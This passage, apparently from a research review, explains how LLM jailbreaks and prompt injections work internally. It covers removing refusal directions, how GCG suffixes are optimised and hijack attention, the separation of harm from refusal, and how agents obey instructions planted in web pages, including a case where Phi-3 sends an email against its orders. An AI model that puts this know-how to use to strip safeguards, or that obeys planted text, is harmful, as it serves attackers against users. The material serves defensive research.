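Removing the direction sets the activation's component along it to zero and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Researchers usually do this at every layer and every token, since a later layer could otherwise restore the component. They usually add the direction at only one layer, with a strength $\alpha$ that they choose.

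When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction, the models answered harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding it made the models refuse even harmless requests. Removing it had little effect on most tests of ability, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found the same drop in seven models. For Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, the score fell from 70.8 to 63.3.

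Anyone with the weights of an open model can remove the direction, but someone who attacks through text can only change the activations indirectly. Suppose activations had just two numbers and the refusal direction was (1, 0). A harmful request produces the activation (3, 1), so its refusal component is 3. Removing the direction would give (0, 1). The attacker instead adds a string of tokens to the request, which moves the activation to (1, 2). Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, describe such a move with two quantities:

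$$\text{push} = \hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{h}_{\text{before}} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}^\top\mathbf{h}_{\text{after}} = 3 - 1 = 2$$

$$\text{orthogonal shift} = \big\|\mathbf{h}^{\perp}_{\text{after}} - \mathbf{h}^{\perp}_{\text{before}}\big\| = |2 - 1| = 1$$

where $\mathbf{h}^{\perp}$ is the part of the activation at right angles to the refusal direction. If the model refuses whenever the refusal component is above 2, the push is enough to explain why the attack works. The orthogonal shift matters only if something outside the refusal direction also affects refusal.

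Arditi and colleagues found that nonsense suffixes used in attacks suppress the refusal direction in a model with 1.8 billion parameters, partly by diverting attention from the request. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues found that the suffixes that also worked on other requests were mostly those that pushed the model's activations strongly away from the refusal direction.

### One direction or several

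Models refuse for many reasons. A chatbot may decline to name the murderer in a mystery novel because the publisher forbids it, or decline to book a table because it cannot make phone calls. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, questions with missing information and tasks beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. The directions for safety and content rules were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or missing abilities.

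But adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect. As the model refused more harmful requests, it also refused more harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in the kind of refusal they produced, such as citing a policy or asking for missing details.

The categories differed more when Joad and colleagues removed a direction. Without the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds nearly disappeared, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Removing a single direction therefore doesn't stop every kind of refusal, although it stops most refusals of the kind that jailbreaks try to overcome.

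Wollschläger and colleagues found several directions even for harmful requests alone. They used gradients to search for a direction with three properties: adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests, removing it makes the model answer harmful ones, and removing it leaves the answers to harmless requests as they were. They then searched for whole regions of such directions, called cones:

$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i \mathbf{b}_i \;\Big|\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{\mathbf{0}\}$$

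The vectors $\mathbf{b}_1, \dots, \mathbf{b}_N$ are at right angles, and every mixture of them with non-negative weights should control refusal. The researchers tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. More of the directions worked badly as dimensions were added, but this happened more slowly in larger models. The researchers suggest that larger models have more room for separate refusal directions because their activations contain more numbers. In Qwen 2.5, the 14-billion-parameter version has 5,120, while the smallest version tested has 1,536.

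Several refusal directions can belong to the same mechanism. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also became weaker in later layers, so the two weren't independent. They therefore looked for directions that could be removed without changing each other's strength in any layer. They found several, though each additional one was less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together let more jailbreaks through, and removing four or more worked better than removing the single direction computed from averages.

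This is reasonable evidence for more than one mechanism, but the search may have favoured similar mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which they had produced by adding or removing the original refusal direction. They mention the shared targets as a limitation.

The researchers also tested whether text can affect one of the independent directions. They trained nonsense suffixes both to suppress it and to make the model begin its reply by agreeing. The suffixes weakened the direction and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. Because they were also trained to produce agreement, their success may not be due to this direction alone.

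### Recognising harm and refusing

A model normally refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, so the difference between the two averages could represent harm, refusal or both. Some researchers choose a different comparison. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, compares prompts that a model refused with prompts it didn't.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated harm from refusal by studying harmful requests that Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B answered and harmless requests that they refused. At the last token of the user's request, the activations for these requests mostly resembled those for other requests of the same type, harmful or harmless. At the last token of the chat template, just before the reply, they resembled those for other requests with the same outcome, refused or answered.

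The template tokens after the request also affect whether the model refuses. When Zhao and colleagues left them out, the share of harmful requests that Llama 3 refused fell from 96.0% to 58.9%. The drop was smaller for Llama 2, from 100.0% to 85.3%, and for Qwen2, from 98.0% to 81.3%.

They then computed a harmfulness direction from the activations at the end of the request and a refusal direction from those at the end of the template. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity was only about 0.1. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so they needed a test in which the two would have opposite effects. After each request, they asked whether the request could cause harm and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

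For a harmless request, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally didn't change it. For a harmful request, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", while subtracting the refusal direction didn't.

The test shows that the directions do different things. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction has no effect on the model's judgement of harm, because refusals also often begin with "No". If adding the direction made the request seem a little more harmful but also made the model more likely to say "No", the second effect could hide the first.

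Zhao and colleagues also measured whether the harm signal survives a jailbreak. For a request with activation $\mathbf{h}^{(l)}$ at its last token, they compared it with the average for harmful and for harmless requests across all $L$ layers:

$$\Delta_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(\mathbf{h}^{(l)}, \boldsymbol{\mu}^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(\mathbf{h}^{(l)}, \boldsymbol{\mu}^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big]$$

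A positive value means that the activations are closer to those for harmful requests. The table gives the share of successful jailbreaks with a positive value:

| Model | Nonsense suffix | Persuasion | Ready-made template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% |

Nonsense suffixes nearly always left the harm signal in place, so they seem to act mainly on refusal. Persuasion, which rewrites the request with arguments for answering it, often made the model represent the request as harmless. Some of the rewritten requests may have been milder than the originals, in which case a weaker harm signal would be correct. The ready-made templates left the signal intact in both Llama models but removed it about half the time in Qwen2, so the same kind of jailbreak can affect models differently.

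### Signals that survive an attack

If an attack leaves some safety signals in place, researchers should be able to find the parts of the model that carry them. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for these parts among the attention heads of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured how strongly each head's output at the end of the prompt pointed towards refusal, and compared the results for harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and successful jailbreak versions of the same harmful requests.

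Some attention heads, mainly in the early layers, contributed much less towards refusal under attack than they did for a plain harmful request. Others, mainly in the middle layers, contributed even more. Both can happen in a jailbreak because the model adds up the outputs of its heads. For example, an early head might contribute 2 towards refusal and a middle head 1. If an attack changes these to −1 and 1.5, the total falls from 3 to 0.5, even though the middle head contributes more.

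Yin and colleagues tested the early heads by suppressing eight of them while giving the model harmful requests it normally refused. The attack success rate rose from 0% to over 95%. Suppressing these heads is enough to bypass refusal, though the researchers say real attacks may also work in other ways. They traced the suppression to the tokens of the attack template rather than those of the request. They also used the surviving signals to detect attacks, as several other activation-based defences do.

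Other successful jailbreaks might involve different heads. Yin and colleagues started with about 10,000 attack prompts, but only 378 on Llama 2 and 176 on Llama 3 turned a refusal into a harmful answer, and they chose the heads based on how the heads behaved in those cases.

### One explanation for all jailbreaks or one for each

Researchers disagree about whether different jailbreaks work in the same way. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024, published at EACL 2026), Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery argue that jailbreaks share a mechanism, which is to make a request look less harmful inside the model. They computed a steering vector from each of several types of jailbreak, including role play, poems and nonsense suffixes, and used it to counteract the other types.

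Most combinations of vector and jailbreak type reduced the attack success rate to zero. The vector from nonsense suffixes did this for 11 of 14 types, and the other three succeeded at most 15% of the time. Some combinations worked less well. With the vector from jailbreaks that ask for a Wikipedia article, another type still succeeded 55% of the time. But vectors from one type worked against so many others that the types probably have something in common.

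There is reason to doubt that this shows a common cause. Zhao and colleagues object that such studies often measure activations at the end of the chat template, where models mainly represent refusal. Jailbreak and harmless prompts may produce similar activations there only because the model is about to answer both.

The other reason is that Joad and colleagues found that many different directions make a model refuse more. A vector from one type of jailbreak might therefore work against another by making refusal more likely in general, even if the two jailbreaks succeed for different reasons.

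Kirch and colleagues (2025) take the opposite view. They collected 10,800 attacks made with 35 methods. According to *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026), Kirch and colleagues concluded that different jailbreak strategies bypass refusal through different mechanisms. The results for suffixes and persuasion in Zhao and colleagues' table also support this view.

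Kumar and Ahuja go further and look for a separate explanation of each successful jailbreak. Their method, LOCA, starts with a harmful request that the model refuses and a jailbreak version that it answers. It then looks for the fewest changes to the jailbreak's activations that would bring the refusal back. Each change affects one token along one direction $\mathbf{v}$, which a sparse autoencoder has linked to a concept such as "requests for computer code":

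$$\mathbf{h}_{\text{jailbreak}} \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_{\text{jailbreak}} - \mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{h}_{\text{jailbreak}} + \mathbf{v}\mathbf{v}^\top\mathbf{h}_{\text{original}}$$

Each change LOCA makes replaces the strength of one concept at one token with its strength in the original request, which the model refused. LOCA uses gradients to estimate which change would bring the model's probabilities for the first word of its reply closest to those for the original request. It makes that change, recalculates the estimates and repeats.

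In Llama 3.1 8B, LOCA needed about six changes on average to restore refusal, or six to eight depending on the layer. It needed about nine in Gemma 3 27B, ten in Qwen 3 8B and twelve in Gemma 2 2B. The two earlier methods that Kumar and Ahuja compared it with usually failed even after 20 changes. The researchers had to adapt those methods, which weren't designed for this task. But LOCA also performed worse when they removed its two improvements, which are evaluating each token separately and recalculating after each change.

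One jailbreak tells Llama to operate in a "developer mode". In a middle layer, LOCA restored refusal by strengthening a concept that is active after harmful requests and weakening one that is active after requests for code. Kumar and Ahuja infer that the jailbreak suppressed the model's usual response to harm and made the request look like an ordinary programming task.

In an earlier layer, restoring refusal took five changes for the same jailbreak, and the jailbreak was harder to explain. The last change strengthened a concept that is most active on harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misinterpreted that concept.

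LOCA has to match each token of the jailbreak with a token of the original request, and matching the request tokens at random worked about as well as the normal method. The particular words that supply the replacement values therefore seem to matter little, which also makes LOCA's explanations less convincing. LOCA finds a short list of changes that restores refusal, but these changes don't necessarily show what the jailbreak did.

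LOCA also counts a refusal as restored when the reply starts with the same token as the original refusal. This test fails if a jailbreak makes the model begin with a refusal and then comply. In 10.0% of the pairs for Llama, the replies to the successful jailbreak and the refused request already started with the same word. Kumar and Ahuja also judged complete replies for 50 jailbreaks on Llama, and LOCA still did better than the two earlier methods.

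The two views may be compatible. A jailbreak has to keep the model from refusing, so many jailbreaks could weaken the same final refusal signal after affecting different parts of the model. LOCA's changes fit this idea. In Llama's early layers, they mostly affected tokens in the user's request, while in the middle layers they shifted toward punctuation and the template tokens just before the reply. If this is right, a single direction can describe the final effect of most jailbreaks without explaining why a particular prompt works.

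### From interventions to causes

If removing a direction from a model's activations stops it from refusing, then the removal caused the model to answer, but this doesn't show that a jailbreak works the same way. To show that, researchers also need to find that the jailbreak weakens the direction and that adding back no more than the jailbreak removed restores refusal. LOCA comes closer to this standard than adding a direction at a hand-picked strength, because it takes its replacement values from a real prompt, while a hand-picked strength can produce activations that no text would.

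Most of these experiments used models with no more than 14 billion parameters. Yin and colleagues included Llama 3 70B in a preliminary analysis but had few successful attacks to study. Arditi and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, but caution that their result may not hold for larger or proprietary models. Wollschläger and colleagues' results give a reason for this caution, because removing one refusal direction may have less effect on larger models if they have more such directions.

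Outside researchers can't run these experiments on closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude because they have only black-box access. A closed model might refuse by a mechanism similar to an open model's, and a jailbreak that works on both would be consistent with that. But the jailbreak could also work on each model for a different reason, and only someone with access to the closed model's activations could tell.

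## How nonsense suffixes work

Some jailbreaks consist of a request followed by about twenty tokens that make no sense to a person. Most of these strings come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a search method that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, or from later versions of it. The search uses only the model's probabilities and gradients, so it produces a working suffix but no explanation of why it works. Researchers have since traced much of the effect to attention, mainly in small open models.

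### What the search optimises

Zou and colleagues didn't look for suffixes that would produce one particular harmful answer. Most requests have many possible answers, and a suffix tuned to one of them would be little use for other requests. They aimed instead for a reply that opens by agreeing and repeating the request. For the chatbot that guards the ending of a detective novel, the opening might be "Sure, here is the name of the murderer". If $x_{1:n}$ is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and $x^\star$ is the chosen opening of $H$ tokens, the search changes the suffix to minimise

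$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n}) = -\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n})$$

Raising the probability of the opening from 0.001 to 0.5 lowers this loss from 6.9 to 0.7. The loss covers only the opening because a model that has begun by agreeing usually continues that way. Qi and colleagues later attributed this weakness to shallow safety training. The opening repeats the request because a suffix could produce a bare "Sure" with an instruction to forget the question and tell a joke.

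An attacker can change a picture in small steps that follow the gradient, but can only change text by swapping whole tokens. GCG therefore uses the gradient to estimate how a swap would change the loss, much as Wallace and colleagues did for their triggers. Because a swap is a large jump, the loss may change much less than estimated, or even in the opposite direction, so the attacker has to run the model with the new token to find out.

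With a suffix of 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 32,000, there are 640,000 single-token swaps. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist the 256 most promising tokens for each position, or 5,120 swaps. It picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each, keeps the one with the lowest loss and starts again. Nasr and colleagues report that this takes 500 steps of 512 queries, or 256,000 queries for one short suffix.

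Choosing among all 20 positions at every step made a large difference. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, chooses one position in advance and tries replacements only there. Zou and colleagues used both methods to try to make Vicuna 7B produce exact harmful strings, with the same number of trials per step. GCG succeeded for 88% of the strings and AutoPrompt for 25%.

The search for suffixes is still unreliable. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that GCG was ineffective on both models studied, a Gemma and a Llama, and uses suffixes from an existing collection instead. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks on text slow and hard to tune, and generally recommend methods that work on the text directly.

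### One suffix for many requests

To make a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues added up the losses for several requests and searched for a single suffix that lowered the total. They started with one request and added the next only when the suffix worked on all the earlier ones. A suffix built on 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new requests to Vicuna 7B and 84% of those to Llama 2 7B Chat.

On Llama 2, suffixes that were each built for one request worked only 56% of the time, while a universal suffix worked more often than that on new requests. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the universal search runs the model on up to 25 requests for every swap it tries. But the universal suffix must exploit something that many requests have in common.

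Suffixes can also become universal without anyone aiming for it. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) ran GCG on Gemma2 2B for 300 requests, one at a time. This gave them 1,200 suffixes, including strings from intermediate steps of the search. They tried every suffix on 741 requests, for nearly 900,000 prompts in total, and had a classifier score the replies. They call the share of requests a suffix works on its universality. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests (about 15), and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

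Many suffixes also did more than produce the agreeing opening that the search optimized for. When the researchers started the reply with that opening themselves, the model complied more often when the prompt contained a GCG suffix than when it contained a row of exclamation marks. If the suffix only served to produce the opening, it should have made no difference here.

### Where the suffix has its effect

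A nonsense suffix may work partly by drawing the model's attention away from the harmful request. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues took one suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B and ran 128 harmful requests with it, without it, and with a random string of the same length. With the random string, activation along the refusal direction stayed high at the last token before the reply. With the suffix, it fell to about the level seen for harmless requests. The eight attention heads that contributed most to refusal normally attended mostly to the request, but much of that attention shifted to the suffix when it was added. They caution that they studied only one suffix on one model.

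Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the idea on many more suffixes. In a chat prompt, the suffix comes at the end of the user's text, and a few chat template tokens follow it before the reply begins. Information can pass from the suffix to later tokens only through attention. The researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked attention to the suffix from one group of later tokens at a time, in every layer. Nearly all the attacks failed when the template tokens could not attend to the suffix, but attacks failed only occasionally when the reply tokens could not.

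The first result is limited evidence because the model computes the first token of its reply from the last template token. If no template token can receive information from the suffix, the reply must start much as it would without the suffix, which for a harmful request means a refusal. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the start of the reply already supplied. With filler or just the word "Sure", blocking still made nearly all the attacks fail. With the full agreeing opening, blocking made more than 60% of the attacks fail for most suffixes. The template tokens must therefore carry information from the suffix that still affects the reply after the model has agreed.

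They also ran the test in the other direction, using 300 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair made the same request, but one attack had succeeded and the other had failed. The researchers copied the attention outputs at the template tokens (what attention adds to those tokens' vectors) from the successful attack into the failed one. This made most of the failed attacks work. Also copying the outputs at the first few tokens of the reply helped only slightly more.

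Copying outputs locates the effect but doesn't show what it consists of. The copied outputs come from a model that is about to comply, so they may contain the decision to comply along with whatever led to it.

### How much of the attention output comes from the suffix

To measure what happens at the template tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues used the fact that an attention output is a sum. Each earlier token $i$ contributes a vector $\mathbf{y}_i$, which is the token's own vector after a fixed transformation, multiplied by its attention weight and added up over the heads. The total at the last template token is $\mathbf{y} = \sum_i \mathbf{y}_i$. The dominance score of a group of tokens $T$, such as the suffix, is the share of this total that the group supplies:

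$$D_T = \frac{\big\langle \sum_{i \in T} \mathbf{y}_i,\; \mathbf{y} \big\rangle}{\|\mathbf{y}\|^2}$$

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request contributes (1, −1), and the other tokens contribute nothing. The total is (4, 0), so the suffix scores 12/16 = 0.75 and the request scores 4/16 = 0.25. The scores of all the tokens always add up to 1, though a group whose contribution points against the total has a negative score.

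The researchers placed GCG suffixes and five other kinds of text of about the same length after the same 30 harmful requests. The other kinds were: random words or characters, irrelevant facts, instructions about style, demands to begin with a greeting, and demands to begin by agreeing (a known hand-written jailbreak). Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes scored more than 1.5 times as high as the other kinds. In successful attacks, the request's own score was also very low. In one example, the request's influence started to fade after layer 7, and the suffix supplied most of the total from about layer 15. The researchers call this hijacking. All the texts were in the same position, just before the template, so position can't explain why GCG suffixes scored higher.

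More universal suffixes also had higher dominance scores. For 350 suffixes on Gemma2 2B, the rank correlation between universality and average dominance was 0.55 in layer 20, one of the layers where it was highest. There was no correlation in the first and last layers. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, the correlation reached 0.62 for 100 suffixes. The relationship also held among prompts that the model refused, which suggests that the score is not high merely because the model is about to comply.

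A correlation of 0.55 is moderate, so a suffix's universality must depend on more than its dominance. But the most universal suffixes all had very high dominance scores, which suggests that a suffix needs strong dominance to work on many requests.

### Strengthening and weakening the effect

If dominance makes suffixes universal, increasing it should make them more universal. Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to GCG's objective that favours suffixes the template tokens attend to more strongly, and still built each suffix for only one request. Average universality rose from 11.2% to 20.9% on Gemma2 2B and from 2.1% to 9.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. On Qwen2.5 1.5B it rose only from 35.1% to 38.6%, which is not much more than the uncertainty of about three points in each figure.

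They also tried weakening the effect. For any prompt, harmful or not, they took the 1% of contributions from the user's text to the template tokens with the highest attention weights and reduced them to a tenth of their size. This doesn't require knowing which tokens belong to a suffix. They tested it on 1,500 GCG prompts for each model, chosen so that 60% had originally worked:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in AlpacaEval score | Change in MMLU score |
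|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | −2.2 points | −1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | −0.9 points | −0.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | −1.6 points | −0.6 points |

AlpacaEval compares a model's replies to harmless requests with those of an older model, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Scores on both drop only slightly, so ordinary work seems to depend on these few strong contributions much less than the attacks do. The researchers built the suffixes without this defence in place, so the results don't show how well it would work against an adaptive attack.

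### Strings placed before the request

Much of this account depends on the suffix coming last. Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026), in *Beyond Suffixes*, used GCG to build strings that go before the request instead, and tested them on 100 requests to each of five open models with about 7 billion parameters. These prefixes had a higher success rate than suffixes on Qwen2.5 7B (60% against 45%) and a lower one on Mistral 7B (71% against 94%). On the other three models, the two rates were within eight percentage points of each other.

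The researchers then measured attention from the opening of the reply to the string and to the request. With suffixes, the string got more attention in the later layers, as earlier work had found. With prefixes, the request kept most of the attention in most layers, even though the attacks had succeeded. The string got a larger share only in the earlier layers.

This doesn't refute Ben-Tov and colleagues, because they measured contributions at the template tokens, while Eddoubi and colleagues averaged attention weights at the reply tokens. A token with a modest attention weight can still make a large contribution if its vector is large. But if the dominance score turned out to be low for successful prefixes too, hijacking would be only one of the ways GCG strings work.

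Prefixes might work differently from suffixes. A token can receive information only from earlier tokens, so a suffix can't change how the model represents the words of the request. It can only compete with those words for attention from later tokens. A prefix comes before the request and can change how the model represents it, so it may not need to draw attention away from it. Eddoubi and colleagues didn't test this, but they recommend combining attention with other internal measurements, such as the refusal direction.

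### What the strings mean to a model

Dominance measures how much a suffix contributes, but the suffix's effect on refusal also depends on what it contributes. A suffix could weaken refusal just by crowding out the request, or it could add something that works against refusal. Yin and colleagues found signs of both in the attention heads whose contribution to refusal changed under attack. In these heads, the words of the request contributed little, and most of the change came from the words of the attack. Their attacks included readable jailbreaks as well as GCG suffixes, so the pattern may not be specific to suffixes.

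Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, tried to name the concepts that a suffix adds to a model's activations. They had language models write pairs of stories for 1,036 pairs of opposite concepts, such as honesty and deception, and used the average difference in activations as a direction for each pair. They then compared activations at the last template token with and without suffixes from a faster version of GCG. In the models they tested, which had 8 to 9 billion parameters, the suffixes moved activations towards concepts such as producing harmful content, disclosing secrets and pursuing a substitute for the real goal. In Qwen3 8B, one of the three largest shifts was towards fulfilling requests written in cipher. That would make sense if the model treats the suffix as a kind of code, but one label among more than a thousand is weak evidence.

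When Scherbakov and colleagues pushed the activations in the opposite direction to these shifts, the replies' average StrongREJECT score fell from 0.527 to 0.079 on Qwen3 8B and from 0.340 to 0.201 on Llama 3.1 8B. Pushing in random directions lowered the scores to 0.377 and 0.332 respectively, so about a third of the drop on Qwen might come from disturbing the model in any direction. The labels also call for some caution, because a model that is about to write something harmful might well represent "producing harmful content" whatever caused it to do so.

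None of this explains why these particular strings dominate attention. They may not be complete nonsense to a model, or even to a person. The example Ben-Tov and colleagues print contains recognisable fragments about tutorials and agreeing, so the search may partly have found a garbled version of the familiar instruction to begin by agreeing. But the hand-written instruction had a much lower dominance score, and the fragments don't explain the difference. Ben-Tov and colleagues also leave open which directions the suffixes amplify and what the non-attention parts of each layer do.

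It is also unclear whether the result extends to larger models or to suffixes generated by other methods. The main analysis covers a model with 2 billion parameters, with some tests repeated on models of 1.5 and 8 billion, and all the optimised suffixes came from GCG or close variants. Larger models have more layers and attention heads between the suffix and the reply, and nobody in these studies measured whether a successful suffix dominates them in the same way.

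## Why models follow instructions hidden in the text they read

The line that the landlord hid on his web page doesn't have to overcome a refusal, as a nonsense suffix does, because it asks for something any user might ask for. It succeeds if the assistant acts on it even though the traveller didn't write it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this attack as indirect prompt injection. In direct prompt injection, which researchers had described the year before, the user types the instruction. Greshake and colleagues instead put it in text that the model would look up. In one demonstration, with GPT-4 and a mock search engine, they split the instructions between the middle of a Wikipedia article and a second text that a particular search would bring up.

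### One sequence for everything

The traveller's assistant is an agent, a language model that can run other programs, called tools, to carry out a task. When she asks for a summary of the reviews, the software puts her request into the chat template after the system prompt, and the model produces a command to fetch the page. The software runs the command and adds the page's text to the sequence, between markers that label it as a tool's output. If the software drops the text's colour, the landlord's white text looks the same as the rest of the page.

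The model then runs again on the whole sequence. Each token of the landlord's line has the same embedding as if the traveller had typed it. The difference is in the marker, perhaps a thousand tokens earlier, and attention has to carry the marker's information forward. Training has taught the model to follow instructions, so a sentence telling AI systems to praise the flat makes a flattering summary more likely. The size of this effect depends on how closely training has tied following instructions to the markers.

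Developers train models to make this connection. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that ordinary chat logs also strengthen it, because their replies almost always obey the system prompt. But the connection is a learned tendency, and it can fail even when no one is attacking the model. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024), Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues set up the open model Phi-3 Medium as an email client, told it never to act on requests in emails, and asked for a summary. One email, about a team event, asked the recipient to send back a confirmation, and the model issued the command to send one.

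### Measuring the separation of instructions and data

Databases once had a similar problem, when text typed into a web form could run as a command, and engineers found ways to keep commands and data apart. To find out how far language models do this, Zverev and colleagues first defined it. They treat a model $g$ as a function with two inputs, an instruction $s$ and some data $d$, and add a short extra request $x$, the probe, to one or the other:

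$$\mathrm{sep}_p(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)\sim p}\; \mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ measures how much the model's replies differ between the two cases, averaged over a distribution $p$ of tasks. A model that joined its two inputs would score zero, because it would behave the same way wherever the probe appeared.

Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the researchers count telltale words instead. In one example, the model has to judge whether a remark about a product launch is positive or negative, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" in the reply shows that the model answered the probe. The separation score is then

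$$\widehat{\mathrm{sep}} = \frac{\text{probes answered as instructions but not as data}}{\text{probes answered as instructions}}$$

and the utility score is the share of all probes that the model answers as instructions. If it answers 80 of 100 probes as instructions, and 50 of those 80 as data too, its separation is 30/80, or 37.5%, and its utility is 80%.

The researchers built 9,160 such cases, called SEP, and tested nine models. They also tried telling each model in the prompt which part was data, and fine-tuning the open models. These are the results for six of the models, with separation first and utility second:

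| Model | No special prompt | Best prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8% / 83.3% | 95.3% / 96.6% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6% / 79.2% | 89.5% / 83.2% | – |
| Gemma 2B | 73.2% / 36.7% | 92.4% / 15.3% | 95.0% / 30.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44.3% / 83.3% | 62.6% / 59.7% | 93.3% / 16.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.8% / 86.0% | 49.8% / 74.0% | 98.4% / 51.6% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 13.3% / 84.8% | 30.8% / 86.2% | 97.0% / 69.2% |

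The first column's test puts the models at a slight disadvantage because the data went into the user's turn, where developers train models to follow instructions. GPT-4 did much better once the prompt explained the difference between instructions and data, though it had helped to write the test cases. It still answered roughly 400 probes that it should have treated as data.

More capable models weren't better at separating their instructions from the text they read. GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5 without a special prompt, and Llama 3 scored lower than Llama 2. The researchers suspect that a weaker model often manages only one of the two tasks, the one it was assigned or the one hidden in the text, while a stronger model does both.

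After fine-tuning, Llama 2 answered only 16.5% of the probes even when they were part of its instructions, so fine-tuning did not solve the problem. The model seems to have learned to ignore extra requests wherever they appear, which is easier than learning to check where they came from.

### How models represent who is speaking

SEP shows that models confuse instructions with data but doesn't explain why. A model might recognize that a line came from a web page and obey it anyway, or it might represent the line as coming from the user. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues for the second explanation.

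They trained probes, simple linear classifiers, to read a token's role from its activation. Real conversations would have been poor training material, because user turns sound like users as well as carrying the user's marker. So they took neutral web text and wrapped the same passages in the markers for each of five roles: system, user, the model's private reasoning, its reply, and tool output. Only the markers differed, so a probe had to learn what the markers do to the activations. The "userness" of token $t$ is the probability that the probe gives to the user role:

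$$\text{Userness}(t) = P(\text{user} \mid \mathbf{h}_t)$$

The researchers then took what users had written in 200 real conversations and put it between tool markers, where a command planted in a web page would appear. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% in four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, although it should have dropped to about zero if the markers determined the role. The probability of the tool role never exceeded 20%.

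Text that sounds like the model's own reasoning had a similar effect. In gpt-oss-20b, reasoning from a conversation about gardening scored 85% for the reasoning role with the correct markers, 83% with no markers and 85% inside user markers. For system messages, however, position mattered most. The later a token came, the less it registered as system text, even when the researchers inserted system markers.

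These readings predict whether an injection works. The researchers hid the same command, to upload a file of secrets, in web pages using 212 different framings, some of which claimed the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the command succeeded 2% of the time when its userness was lowest and 70% when it was highest.

The framings differed in more than userness, so this alone doesn't prove that role confusion caused the successes. A test with forged reasoning gives better evidence. Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning, written in a model's own style, to harmful requests. The attack worked about as often with absurd justifications (60%) as with plausible ones (63%). When they kept the arguments but removed the style, success fell from 61% to 10%. The style clearly matters, though the researchers changed it by rewriting the text rather than by altering the activations directly.

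Attention is probably part of the mechanism. *Heads of Security* (2026) cites work in which certain attention heads shift their attention from the user's instruction to the planted one, much as heads shift from a harmful request to a nonsense suffix. *IterInject* (2026) tested this in Qwen3.5 27B by blocking attention to the planted text in 28 successful injections. Blocking it in the middle-to-late layers stopped about nine of them (32%), compared with about four (14%) for early layers and three (11%) for late ones. The sample is small, and most of the injections still worked whichever layers were blocked.

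### Training a ranking of sources

If models obey the wrong text because nobody taught them whose instructions count, teaching them should help. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They ranked the system prompt above user messages and user messages above tool output, then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow lower-ranked instructions only when they were consistent with higher-ranked ones.

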